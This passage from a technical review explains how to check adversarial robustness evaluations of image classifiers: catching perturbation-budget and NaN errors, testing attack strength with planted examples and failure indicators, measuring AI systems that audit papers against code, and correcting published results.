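The script doesn't check for NaN ("not a number") values, which an attack can produce, for example, by dividing by a gradient of zero. If a single value among the 10,000 images is NaN, the largest change is also NaN, and the comparison "NaN is greater than ε" is false. The script therefore reports no violation in any image. Its test of the pixel range has the same flaw. The pseudocode above avoids this problem by checking for NaN directly and by testing whether the distance is at most ε, which is false for NaN, instead of whether it is greater than ε.

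The other gap is that the script reads ε from a settings file which, according to the *cifar10 challenge* instructions, also holds the settings for the organizers' own PGD attack. If someone enters 16 instead of 8 there, the attack will use the wrong budget and still pass the check. Contest organizers can avoid this by using their own copy of the file, but a researcher checking their own work should type the budget into the second script by hand.

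AutoAttack has a simpler check built in. At the end of a run at 8/255, it prints a line like this:

```
max Linf perturbation: 0.03137, nan in tensor: 0, max: 1.00000, min: 0.00000
```

The log line gives the largest change, the number of missing values and the pixel range. With five decimals, readers of the log can tell whether the budget was 8/255 (0.03137) or 0.031 (0.03100).

However, AutoAttack measures the change from whatever images the user passed to it. If a researcher runs it twice and passes the first run's output to the second, it will print 0.03137 both times, while the total change from the original images may be twice as large. The printed value also doesn't show whether the input images were on the wrong scale. According to Croce and Hein's instructions, the function returns the attacked images, so saving them for a separate check takes one more line of code.

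### Reading the code

The checking script detects violations but does not show what causes them. It also does not flag an attack that enforces too small a budget. An auditor should therefore read the attack code as well. Four questions cover most of the documented errors.

1. **Which image does the clamp refer to?** Fort prints the relevant line of the self-ensemble attack, which limits the difference between `X_pgd.data` and `X.data` to the range from −ε to ε. This is correct if `X` is the original photograph. Inside the function, though, `X` is only a name for whatever the caller passed in, so the auditor has to follow it outward, through every call, to the line that loads the dataset.
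2. **Where does the code convert ε?** Searching for "255", "mean" and "std" usually finds the places. There should be exactly one conversion between the number in the paper and the number in the clamp, and the step size should go through it too. Two correct-looking conversions in different files divide the budget by 255 twice.
3. **What does each stage pass to the next?** Restarts, rounds and combined attacks all need the original image as well as the current one. A stage that receives only one image can't measure the total change. Copies are another trap. In Python, the line `x_adv = x` doesn't copy an image but gives it a second name. If the code then changes `x_adv` in place, the "original" changes with it, and the attack will measure a distance of zero however far the image has moved.
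4. **Do default values override the reported settings?** A function may have its own default for ε and ignore a setting that arrives under a slightly different name, such as `epsilon` instead of `eps`. Command-line options can also override a settings file. The surest check is to print ε, the step size and the number of steps inside the attack function, at the moment the code uses them.

A library's default settings can matter a great deal even if the budget is right. Cinà and colleagues found that APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another on *AttackBench*'s measure of closeness to the optimum. They say such gaps often come from details like the number of restarts or the loss function. A paper that reports only "APGD" and ε omits these details.

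### Tests that fail on a violation

Researchers change their attack code often, and each change can break a limit that previously worked, so automatic tests can rerun the check every time. The tests should cover the whole attack, with all its rounds, because a test of the PGD function alone would have passed in the self-ensemble case.

```
test: the complete attack stays inside the budget
    x    = images that include the values 0, 100/255, 128/255 and 1
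    keep = a true copy of x
    for model in (always rewards brighter pixels, always rewards darker pixels):
        for eps in (0, 4/255, 8/255):
            out = complete_attack(model, x, eps, rounds = 3)
            require x = keep
            require max |out − keep| ≤ eps + 0.000001
            require 0 ≤ out ≤ 1

test: the checking script rejects bad files
    for each file with one fault (a value changed by 9/255, a NaN,
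             a value of 1.01, two images swapped, one image missing):
        require that the checking script reports a failure
```

Each of the two artificial models has a gradient that always points the same way, so the attack pushes every pixel as far as the code allows. With a real model, the perturbation might move back and forth and never reach the faulty limit. Three rounds are enough to expose accumulation. With the faulty loop and a budget of 8/255, the test fails because the perturbation exceeds the budget by 16 levels. A budget of zero catches clamps to the wrong pixel range, and comparing `x` with `keep` catches the copying error.

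The second test is easy to forget. A checking script that has never rejected anything may be unable to, as the NaN example shows. Planting a known fault tests whether the script can reject one.

All these tests also pass if the attack does nothing, so they need to run alongside tests of the attack's strength.

### AI systems that compare papers with code

Few reviewers have time to read a paper's code, but AI systems can now do some of this work. Several 2026 studies measured how many errors these systems find and how often they raise false alarms.

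For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real cases in which a paper and its code disagree, from GitHub issues and from papers that tried to reproduce earlier work. They gave 22 language models the paper and the code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the known discrepancies. The models did worst when the code contained something important that the paper left out, and they found fewer discrepancies as the paper and code got longer. To measure false alarms, the researchers checked three models' reports on 20 papers by hand, and 70% to 95% were correct, depending on the model.

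*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raised the detection rate on the same 92 cases by dividing the work among several AI agents. Some take a claim from the paper and look for it in the code, while others start from the code and look for the matching passage in the paper. The agents then filter out trivial differences. With GPT-5.4, this system found 80.4% of the cases, compared with 58.7% for a single agent. The published percentages imply 74 cases against 54, with five false alarms each. The cases come from public sources, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. But on 20 recent conference papers, 45 of the system's 48 reports were also valid, though nobody knows how many discrepancies it missed.

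The rates are lower for problems that users ran into. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,553 problems that people reported on GitHub when they tried to use the code of 1,149 machine learning papers. The agents could read the paper and the code but not run anything. On papers from one 2026 conference, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, identified 25.4% of the reported problems exactly and 58.1% at least roughly. It was better at finding missing files and wrong configurations than code that runs normally but gives a wrong number, as code with a budget error usually does.

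Li and colleagues give a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. This is how often an agent still reported a particular problem after the developers had fixed it, not the share of all its reports that were wrong.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured false alarms more directly by including correct programs. When an AI auditor read each short piece of scientific code eight times, it flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. With a single reading, it flagged 61.7% and 19.8%. The false alarm rate was much higher, at 68.7%, when the instructions presented the whole research problem and not just the step that the code was meant to solve. Some of the "correct" programs may have real faults that the tests missed, so the false alarm rates could be somewhat too high.

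| Study | What the AI system looked for | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | 92 discrepancies between paper and code | 46.7% (best models) | 5–30% of reports on 20 papers |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 92 discrepancies | 80.4% | 6.3% of reports |
| Li and colleagues | Problems reported by users | 25.4% exactly, 58.1% roughly | Up to 3.5%, for fixed problems only |
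| Dong | Faulty scientific programs, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% of correct programs |

The last column mixes different measures, which matters in practice. Suppose one evaluation script in ten has a serious error and an auditor performs as Dong's did with one reading. Among 100 scripts, it would flag about 6 of the 10 faulty ones and 18 of the 90 correct ones, so only a quarter of its warnings would be right.

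None of these studies tested budget errors specifically. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude ordinary bugs and wrong default values that a user can correct in the settings, and many budget errors are one or the other. A direct test would be easy to build. Researchers could take attack code that passes the checking script, plant the faulty loop or a wrong conversion in half of the copies, and count how many of the planted errors an AI system finds and how many sound copies it flags.

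Another of Dong's experiments suggests using an ordinary program to find numbers that disagree and an AI auditor to find errors the program misses. Dong built 74 faulty research reports. In 49 of them, the report, the results file and the log disagreed somewhere, and a simple program that compared the numbers caught every one. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three places. The program caught none of these, while the AI auditor flagged 23, usually by working out the result from the code. Two of those flags rested on wrong calculations.

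The self-ensemble error was of the second kind, because the log and the paper reported the same invalid accuracy. Measuring the images exposed the error, which comparing documents could not have done. An AI system that reads the code might also notice that a loop passes the wrong image along. A false alarm about this type of error does little harm, because anyone with the saved images can run the checking script and rule the error out within minutes.

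## How to check that an attack makes full use of its budget

An attack can stay within its budget and still be too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compared three attacks on one CIFAR-10 defense at the same budget. The defense's accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD, and 0.71% under FAB. An evaluator who saw only the PGD result would have had no reason to suspect that the defense had almost no robustness. Several tests can expose a weak attack even when the model's true robust accuracy is unknown.

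### Reading the accuracy-budget curve

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, up to a budget large enough for the attack to succeed on every image. On a correct curve, accuracy never rises as the budget grows, stays below the ceilings that the pixel range imposes, and reaches 0% for any useful model. Sabre's curve, for example, failed the second condition because its accuracy was far above the ceiling.

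An evaluator can draw the curve by running the attack afresh at each budget, which is slow. A smallest-change attack such as FAB needs only one run, because the evaluator can then count how many images needed a change larger than each budget. But a curve drawn this way can't rise, however bad the attack is, so only the ceilings and the end point still provide a check. The same is true if the evaluator runs the attack at each budget but keeps every success from smaller budgets.

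The end point is often the most informative part. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks on machine learning for voting, ran several attacks with a budget of 255/255, which lets every pixel take any value. One ResNet-20 network still had 16% accuracy under the iterative attack MIM. Only the single-step FGSM reached 0% on any ResNet-20 model. The researchers concluded that the models masked their gradients when the attacks used the standard loss function, and concentrated on improving APGD.

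A curve can also look normal when the attack is weak. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) tested binary networks, a compressed type of neural network, with PGD at different budgets and found no sign of gradient masking. Changing the number of steps revealed the masking, and so did a black-box attack, which succeeded more often than PGD even though it used no gradients from the model.

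A budget that is too small is easier to detect from the curve on some datasets than on others. If the code halves every budget, the curve stretches to twice its width. A strong MNIST defense with 95% accuracy at 0.3 would then appear to have at least 95% accuracy at 0.5, far above the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, the same mistake would probably go unnoticed. At the rate of four points per grey level estimated earlier for TRADES, accuracy reaches zero at about 21 grey levels, or 42 on the stretched curve. Real curves flatten as they fall, so they would reach zero later, but 42 is far below 127.5, where the ceiling begins to apply. The mistake would be easier to see in the saved images, where the largest change would be 4/255 instead of 8/255.

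### Comparing the attack with others

Carlini and colleagues also list comparisons whose outcome an evaluator can predict in advance:

| Expected result | Likely fault if it doesn't hold | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps succeed more often than one | Bad step size or useless gradients | Faults that weaken both attacks |
| Doubling the number of steps changes almost nothing | The attack stopped too early | An attack that is stuck |
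| White-box attacks succeed more often than black-box ones | Gradient masking | Defenses that defeat both |
| The attack succeeds more often than random noise | A badly broken attack | Most weak attacks, since noise is easy to beat |
| The attack reproduces a known result on a known model | A bug in the attack code | Problems that only the new defense causes |

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, according to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some defenses have required a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. When Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary PGD for 500 steps against the self-ensemble, without adapting it to the defense, accuracy was 54.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62% under AutoAttack, and 34.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 48%. They think the extra steps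 helped the attack work despite the defense's randomness.

If doubling the number of steps doesn't change the result, the attack may have converged, or it may never have moved. An attack doesn't move if the gradient is zero, however many steps it takes. Plotting the loss at each step for a few images distinguishes the two cases.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks works best image by image. Suppose that out of 100 images, a gradient attack breaks 50 and a black-box attack breaks 40. The gradient attack breaks more in total, as expected, but if 10 of the 40 are images it didn't break, then it missed adversarial perturbations on at least 10 images. RobustBench automatically compares only the totals, and flags a model if the gradient-free Square attack leaves lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do.

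The checklist suggests trying random noise at least 10,000 times per image. An attack that does worse than random noise is useless, but doing better is only weak evidence that the attack is strong.

A model whose accuracy under attack is already known is a good test of the attack's code. For example, a strong ℓ∞ attack on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues should leave about 44% accuracy at 8/255. DeepSec's FGSM would have failed such a test. The test might not have caught Sabre's fault, which was in the wrapper around the defense and would not have affected an attack on an ordinary network.

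Carlini and colleagues recommend looking for faults of that kind by attacking simplified versions of the defense. An evaluator can remove the parts that are supposed to provide robustness. If the attack still fails, something other than those parts is blocking it. With a randomized defense, the evaluator can fix the random choices, get the attack to work, and then turn the randomness back on.

### Planting an adversarial example

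All these comparisons measure one attack against another, and both may be weak. Zimmermann and colleagues found a way around this by changing the model so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. A good attack should then succeed almost every time. For an ordinary classifier, the test treats each image separately:

1. Draw 999 random images from inside the allowed set and one from a corner of it, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε.
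2. Pass the original and the 1,000 new images through the network without its last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the label 0 to the original and the 999 inner images, and the label 1 to the corner image. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this original.
4. Run the attack under test on the new model, starting from the original. It succeeds if it finds any allowed image with the label 1.
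5. Search for such an image by random sampling as well, to see how easy the task is.

The rest of the network stays the same, so anything in it that spoils the gradients also spoils them in the new model. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95 and also require the attack to do much better than random sampling.

The tester chooses how hard the test is by moving the dividing line between the two labels. Moving it closer to the corner image makes the target smaller. Even a strong attack may miss a target that is too small, while almost any attack will pass if the target is too large. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random sampling succeeds about as often at that difficulty, the attack has failed the test.

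For defenses that reject suspicious images, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted image. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task. The inverted version therefore plants an image that the detector rejects, and the attack has to find it.

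### What the planted-example test found

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Two of the 13 defenses had not been broken before.

For the first defense, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04, meaning it found the planted example 4% of the time. The code had left batch normalization, a step that rescales values inside the network, in a mode where its statistics kept changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0. On the real defense, the same corrections reduced robust accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

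The other defense, by Yang and colleagues, uses a detector that the original attack did not account for. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack designed to also evade the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one, the attack code was sound, but the evaluation gave the attack the model's own prediction instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong about an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this error because the new model is always right about the original image. In the other, random sampling found a target more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the task harder.

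All 13 original evaluations turned out to be flawed, so the 11 failures measure how often the test detects a problem, but not how often it raises a false alarm. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defenses did not pass the test either, although the paper's abstract says that these attacks pass. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that even better attacks are possible, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

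Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the self-ensemble's original evaluation, which passed only 60% of the time. The attack therefore missed about 40% of the adversarial examples that were certain to exist. This result doesn't measure the defense's true accuracy, but it was a strong reason not to trust the published figure, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan could have found it before publication.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the attack uses its whole budget, either. The planted image is at the edge of the allowed set, but the new last layer may give the same label to images much closer to the original. An attack with half the right budget could find one of those.

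### Signs of failure during the attack

The planted-example test shows that an attack is weak but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six signs that a program can look for while the attack runs, each with a fix. They re-evaluated seven defenses on 100 test images each:

| Sign | How the program detects it | Fix | Example: accuracy before and after |
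|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or causes an error | Use an approximate gradient | Defensive distillation, 95% → 1% |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many random draws | Random image transformations, 32% → 0% |
| Silent success | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final image doesn't | Return the best image found | k-Winners-Take-All, 67% → 9% |
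| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the loss's total improvement | Use more or larger steps | An ensemble of diverse networks, 48% → 0% |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified model but not the real defense | Attack the whole defense | JPEG compression, 74% → 1% |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the budget | Change the loss function | Deep neural rejection, 75% → 3% |

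Several of these evaluations had more than one fault, so the drops in accuracy usually reflect a combination of fixes. The ensemble is the simplest case, since increasing PGD from the original ten steps to 100 was enough to reduce its accuracy from 48% to zero.

Silent success is an easily overlooked fault in which an attack finds an image that the model misclassifies but returns a later one that the model classifies correctly. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. In the original evaluation of the random transformations, the attack discarded a success this way on 33% of the images.

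The program first checks about ten images for missing or unstable gradients, because either problem makes the rest of the attack pointless. After the full run, it checks for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If none of these appears and the attack still fails, it runs an attack with no budget limit on a small sample.

Pintor and colleagues found none of the signs in two evaluations they considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. But when they ran APGD on six other robust models, the unlimited attack failed on some images for every model. They called all six evaluations unreliable, though later results suggest that judgment was too sweeping.

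### The same attack in different libraries

*AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, allowing each at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one pass through the model, either forward to get an answer or backward to get a gradient. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful change that any attack found. These changes form a best-known accuracy-budget curve, and an attack's score depends on how close its own curve comes:

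score = (B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the best-known curve)

B is the model's ordinary accuracy times the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. For example, if ordinary accuracy is 90% and the best-known curve reaches zero at a budget of 0.1, B is 0.09. If the areas are 0.045 for the attack and 0.03 for the best-known curve, the score is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 75%.

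The gap between 90.9% and 26% for APGD, mentioned earlier, was measured with ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10. ART's version starts the search from five random points by default, while the original starts from one. The extra starts used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, so the gap may be much smaller without a query limit.

On ImageNet, the original code was weaker than the version in the AdvLib library. It scored 36.2% against 95.9% under ℓ2, and 39.1% against 97% under ℓ∞. The two versions use different loss functions by default. Running an attack's original code is therefore not always the safest choice.

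The comparison also uncovered programming errors. Torchattacks' version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change, can fail with an indexing error, as can Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN. The original code of the BB attack crashes if any of its starting images is classified correctly. Foolbox's version of BB runs without crashing but succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images with no limit on the size of the change, when a working attack should reach 100%. Some versions of FAB and another attack, C&W, compute two gradients where one would be enough, so they take fewer steps with the same number of queries.

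### Combining smallest-change attacks

None of the attacks in *AttackBench* scored 100%, so a combination can do better than any single one. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined attacks that look for the smallest harmful change. Their program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds either a new attack or extra queries for one already in the set, choosing whichever improves the score most per query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others.

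At the standard budgets, the results with 12,000 queries depended on the norm:

| Norm | Models on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower than AutoAttack |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The largest gain was on an ImageNet model under ℓ2, where accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly ahead, but with 1,000 images per model, a difference of 0.2 points is only two images.

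These results also help to assess the warnings from Pintor and colleagues. On one of their six models, from Rebuffi and colleagues, unlimited attacks failed on four or five of ten images. For a Rebuffi model that may be the same one, AutoAttack and the new combination both give 61.9% at 8/255, so an attack can evidently have trouble at huge budgets and still give a good estimate at a small one. Another of the six, from Stutz and colleagues, kept 90% accuracy under APGD, and the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. Scionis and colleagues list a Stutz model with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. If that is the same model, the warning was fully justified.

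Each smallest-change attack yields a curve of robust accuracy against budget, so Scionis and colleagues could also check whether the ranking of defenses depends on the budget. Across the ℓ2 budgets they tested with AutoAttack, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking.

They suggest a shortcut for rejecting weak defenses. If a new defense's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defense's curve after 12,000, the test can stop, because further queries can only lower the new curve. This correctly predicts the result of the full test, but it doesn't prove that the new defense is less robust. Both curves are upper bounds, and a better attack might lower the established defense's curve more than the new one's.

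Scionis and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the method. The score measures how close a combination comes to the best attack in the pool, which contains only gradient attacks. If a defense masks its gradients, all of these attacks may fail, and a weak combination could still score close to 100%.

### Where AutoAttack fails

The clearest example of AutoAttack failing is a random ensemble built by Boytsov and colleagues, which had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack with the same budget. The 99% confidence intervals are ±2.5 and ±3.6 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The remaining accuracy is probably due largely to the adversarially trained classifiers in the ensemble, since similar ensembles of ordinary classifiers had almost no accuracy under adaptive attack.

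Black-box attacks partly worked on a single member of such an ensemble, so comparing their results with PGD's on that member would have raised suspicion. This is a good reason to follow Carlini and colleagues' advice to test with the randomness fixed.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a randomized model, but Boytsov and colleagues say the warning is easy to miss. They also point out that a model can be random by accident, for example if a researcher leaves a PyTorch model in training mode with dropout on.

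AutoAttack runs the same way on every defense, but the most effective step against a new defense may depend on how that defense works. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues made their largest single gain against the self-ensemble by replacing CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial examples, which reduced the self-ensemble's accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. No fixed set of attacks would include that step, because CrossMax was new.

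### Why tests can't prove robustness, and what proofs add

An attack examines only a tiny part of the allowed set. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 usually lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image take 17 levels, which gives more than 10³⁷⁰⁰ allowed images. In the ℓ∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used fewer than 7,000 queries per image. However many images the attacks try, a model could classify all of them correctly and still misclassify another allowed image. Passing more tests makes this less likely for a real model but can't rule it out. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but doesn't show that a program has none.

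Certified methods supply the lower bound that attacks can't. If C is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a proof of robustness at ε, and A is the accuracy under a valid attack, the true robust accuracy R(ε) satisfies

C ≤ R(ε) ≤ A

If C is 40% and A is 45%, even a perfect attack could lower the result by only five points. If C is 5% instead, a perfect attack could lower it by up to 40 points. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2019 that most of these proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best defenses without proofs often had much higher estimated robustness. The proofs also cover only the images tested, not new ones.

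Even when C is low, a single image can reveal an error. If an attack fools the model on an image that has a proof for the same norm and budget, either the proof is wrong or the attack has gone over its budget. Measuring the distance between the perturbed image and the original will show whether the attack exceeded the budget.

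## How published robustness results are corrected

By the time someone finds a budget error, the wrong number often appears in the paper, the preprint, a leaderboard, and other papers that quote it. No single step corrects every copy. The self-ensemble attack preprint, for example, kept its wrong figures for at least seven weeks after the attackers publicly acknowledged the bug.

### What each route reaches

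| Route | Who learns of the error | What stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private message | The authors | Everything public, until they act |
| Public issue in the code repository | People who read the issues | The paper and its numbers |
| Critical note or blog post | People who follow the topic | The original, which usually has no link to the note |
| New preprint version | Anyone who opens the preprint's main page | The conference version, copies on other sites, papers that quote the old numbers |
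| Withdrawal | Anyone who looks up the paper | Copies and quotations |
| Conference erratum | Readers of the official version | Copies and quotations |
| Leaderboard change | People who consult the leaderboard | Papers that quote the old ranking |

A private message is a sensible first step because the critic may be mistaken and the authors know their own code. It can also work quickly, as it did for Fort. But the reply may stay private. Madaan and colleagues told Croce and Hein privately that the ℓ1 budget printed in their own paper was wrong, and other readers could learn this because Croce and Hein reported it in theirs.

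A public issue leaves a record that other users can find, although nobody has to answer it. A critical note is easier to cite, but people who read only the original may never see it. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from research on adversarial examples. A critique published in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the well-known 2019 paper it criticizes. Critiques would probably get fewer citations even if everyone read them, so the figure exaggerates the problem, but the gap is very large. Some critics don't write anything formal. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competitor, but he never documented this outside Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

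A new preprint version replaces the text that most readers will open, so a paper that quotes the old 3.5% may now link to a report that gives 10.9%. Fort avoided this mismatch in his note by citing the address of version 1, which still leads to the report he was criticizing.

Withdrawing a report is often excessive because it removes valid results along with faulty ones. Withdrawing the self-ensemble report, for example, would have removed the valid results of its first three attack stages.

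### The RobustBench fix of May 2022

RobustBench also ranks ImageNet models on ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with artificial damage such as noise, blur or fog. These images are already 224 by 224 pixels, the size the evaluation needed, but according to the project's news list, Croce and colleagues found that their code enlarged each one to 256 by 256 and then cut out the central 224 by 224.

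The models therefore received only the central 196 by 196 pixels of each original, enlarged by 14%, leaving out about 23% of the picture. Enlarging also blends neighboring pixels, which may soften some kinds of noise. Either effect could help one model more than another. When Croce and colleagues removed the unnecessary step in May 2022, the top two entries changed places.

This error was in preprocessing rather than the perturbation budget, since the corruptions in ImageNet-C are fixed in advance and the test has no attacker or ε. The case still shows how well a leaderboard can handle a correction, because the maintainers control the code and the ranking and can fix the error for every model at once without asking each model's authors. In their two-sentence notice, they give the cause, link to the public issue and say that the ranking changed. They don't name the two models or give the old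 and new accuracies, so anyone who quoted the earlier figures has to look elsewhere to find out how far off they were.

RobustBench can also correct other people's overestimates. Its maintainers accept results from outside adaptive attacks and aim to show the best known robust accuracy for each model. This doesn't help with the self-ensemble, because the leaderboard excludes randomized defenses.

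### How the first version of the self-ensemble report survives

In January 2026, a mirror site that converts preprints to web pages still carried *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, eleven months after the authors had replaced it. The mirrored copy has the old title, gives accuracies of 4% and 1% in the abstract, and contains no warning. It also gives the attack's success rate on CIFAR-100 as above 99%, while the corrected report gives "more than 85%".

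The new title makes the old copy harder to recognize as outdated, because a search for the old title may return only the old text. The corrected report's opening notice mentions an earlier version but doesn't give its title.

People assessing the defense had evidence that didn't depend on the faulty loop. Before the first version appeared, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had posted a public comment titled "Robustness evaluation seems invalid" on OpenReview, a site that hosts peer reviews. The first version cites this comment and describes the attack in it as similar to its own. The three later became the second team on the corrected report.

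### What publishers allow

Conference proceedings can be harder to correct than preprints. *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, quotes a reply from IEEE, the engineering society whose symposium accepted DeepSec, AI-Guardian and Sabre. IEEE treated each conference as a separate publication, with no later issue in which a correction could appear. It would fix a misspelled author name in its database, but it wouldn't edit a published PDF unless the file was unreadable. Authors could correct their work in a later publication. The rule may have changed since 2020.

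A publisher can attach a correction and still keep the original, which meets this rule's reasonable aim of preventing anyone from quietly rewriting the record. ACM (2018), another large computing society, adopted a policy that requires a clear account of every change and the reason for it, while the unchanged version stays available. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, also accepts errata and revised papers. In its instructions, *Requesting Corrections*, it promises to try to process them within four weeks. It puts a watermark on the front page of revised papers and on every page of retracted ones.

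The largest machine learning conferences generally have no process for correcting published papers, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. They have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and they can't force its authors to withdraw it. Authors rarely withdraw a paper voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

### A track for refutations and critiques

In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. It would publish peer-reviewed criticism of earlier papers and link each critique to the paper it concerns. The criticized authors could take part in the review. Reviewers would judge a critique by how rigorous and constructive it is, whether it affects a central claim, and how influential the criticized work has been.

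One objection they discuss is that conferences already accept important critiques in their main tracks, and have even given one an award. They answer that reviewers are often indifferent to the older work or, less commonly, connected to its authors. This is plausible, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal. Another objection is that a special track would attract petty or hostile submissions. They would address this with the review criteria and a right of reply.

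The third objection is that the critiques may themselves be wrong, and their example is the first attack on the self-ensemble. They wrongly credit the attackers with discovering the errors themselves. Fort found the bug, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the case better support for the proposal, because Fort, who co-wrote the criticized paper, caught the error once he could read the attack code. Ordinary reviewers might well have missed it, since the reviewers of Sabre and AI-Guardian missed impossible numbers in the papers themselves. A critique track for robustness research should therefore require the attack code and the saved images as well as a right of reply.

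Errata would still be needed alongside such a track. A wrong ε in a little-cited paper is worth correcting, but the paper probably wouldn't be influential enough to qualify for the track, and an author who wants to fix one row of a table shouldn't have to write a new paper.

The organizers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began as a small experiment in 2018, announced in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* that it would become an official track of the 2026 conference. They say that a careful but unsuccessful attempt to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. The accepted papers are due to be presented in Sydney between 6 and 13 December 2026.

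The track is narrower than the proposal. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal TMLR must first accept a study, which then appears in TMLR's proceedings rather than those of NeurIPS. The study must be about papers published in 2025 or later, which rules out a new study of DeepSec, AI-Guardian, Sabre or the original self-ensemble paper. The call also doesn't provide for linking a failed reproduction to the paper it tested, so readers of that paper may still not learn about it.

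### How common errors are

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations, and tables that contradict the text, in 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

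Most of these mistakes are minor. The checker marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive, meaning it could change a result or mislead a typical reader, in about 27% of all the papers sampled (23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers).

To test the checker, the researchers reviewed 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the researchers confirmed the mistakes themselves, they took the 316 cases from papers with at least one flag for a substantive mistake, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

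The study provides little evidence about budget errors in particular, because the checker analyzed papers and not code. The checker might have flagged Sabre's impossible table, but it couldn't have detected the faulty loop in the self-ensemble attack.

AI reviewers can also miss information that a paper leaves out. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. Robustness papers also have omissions, such as DeepSec's missing number of attack iterations. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it's unclear how much extra work combining the systems would take.

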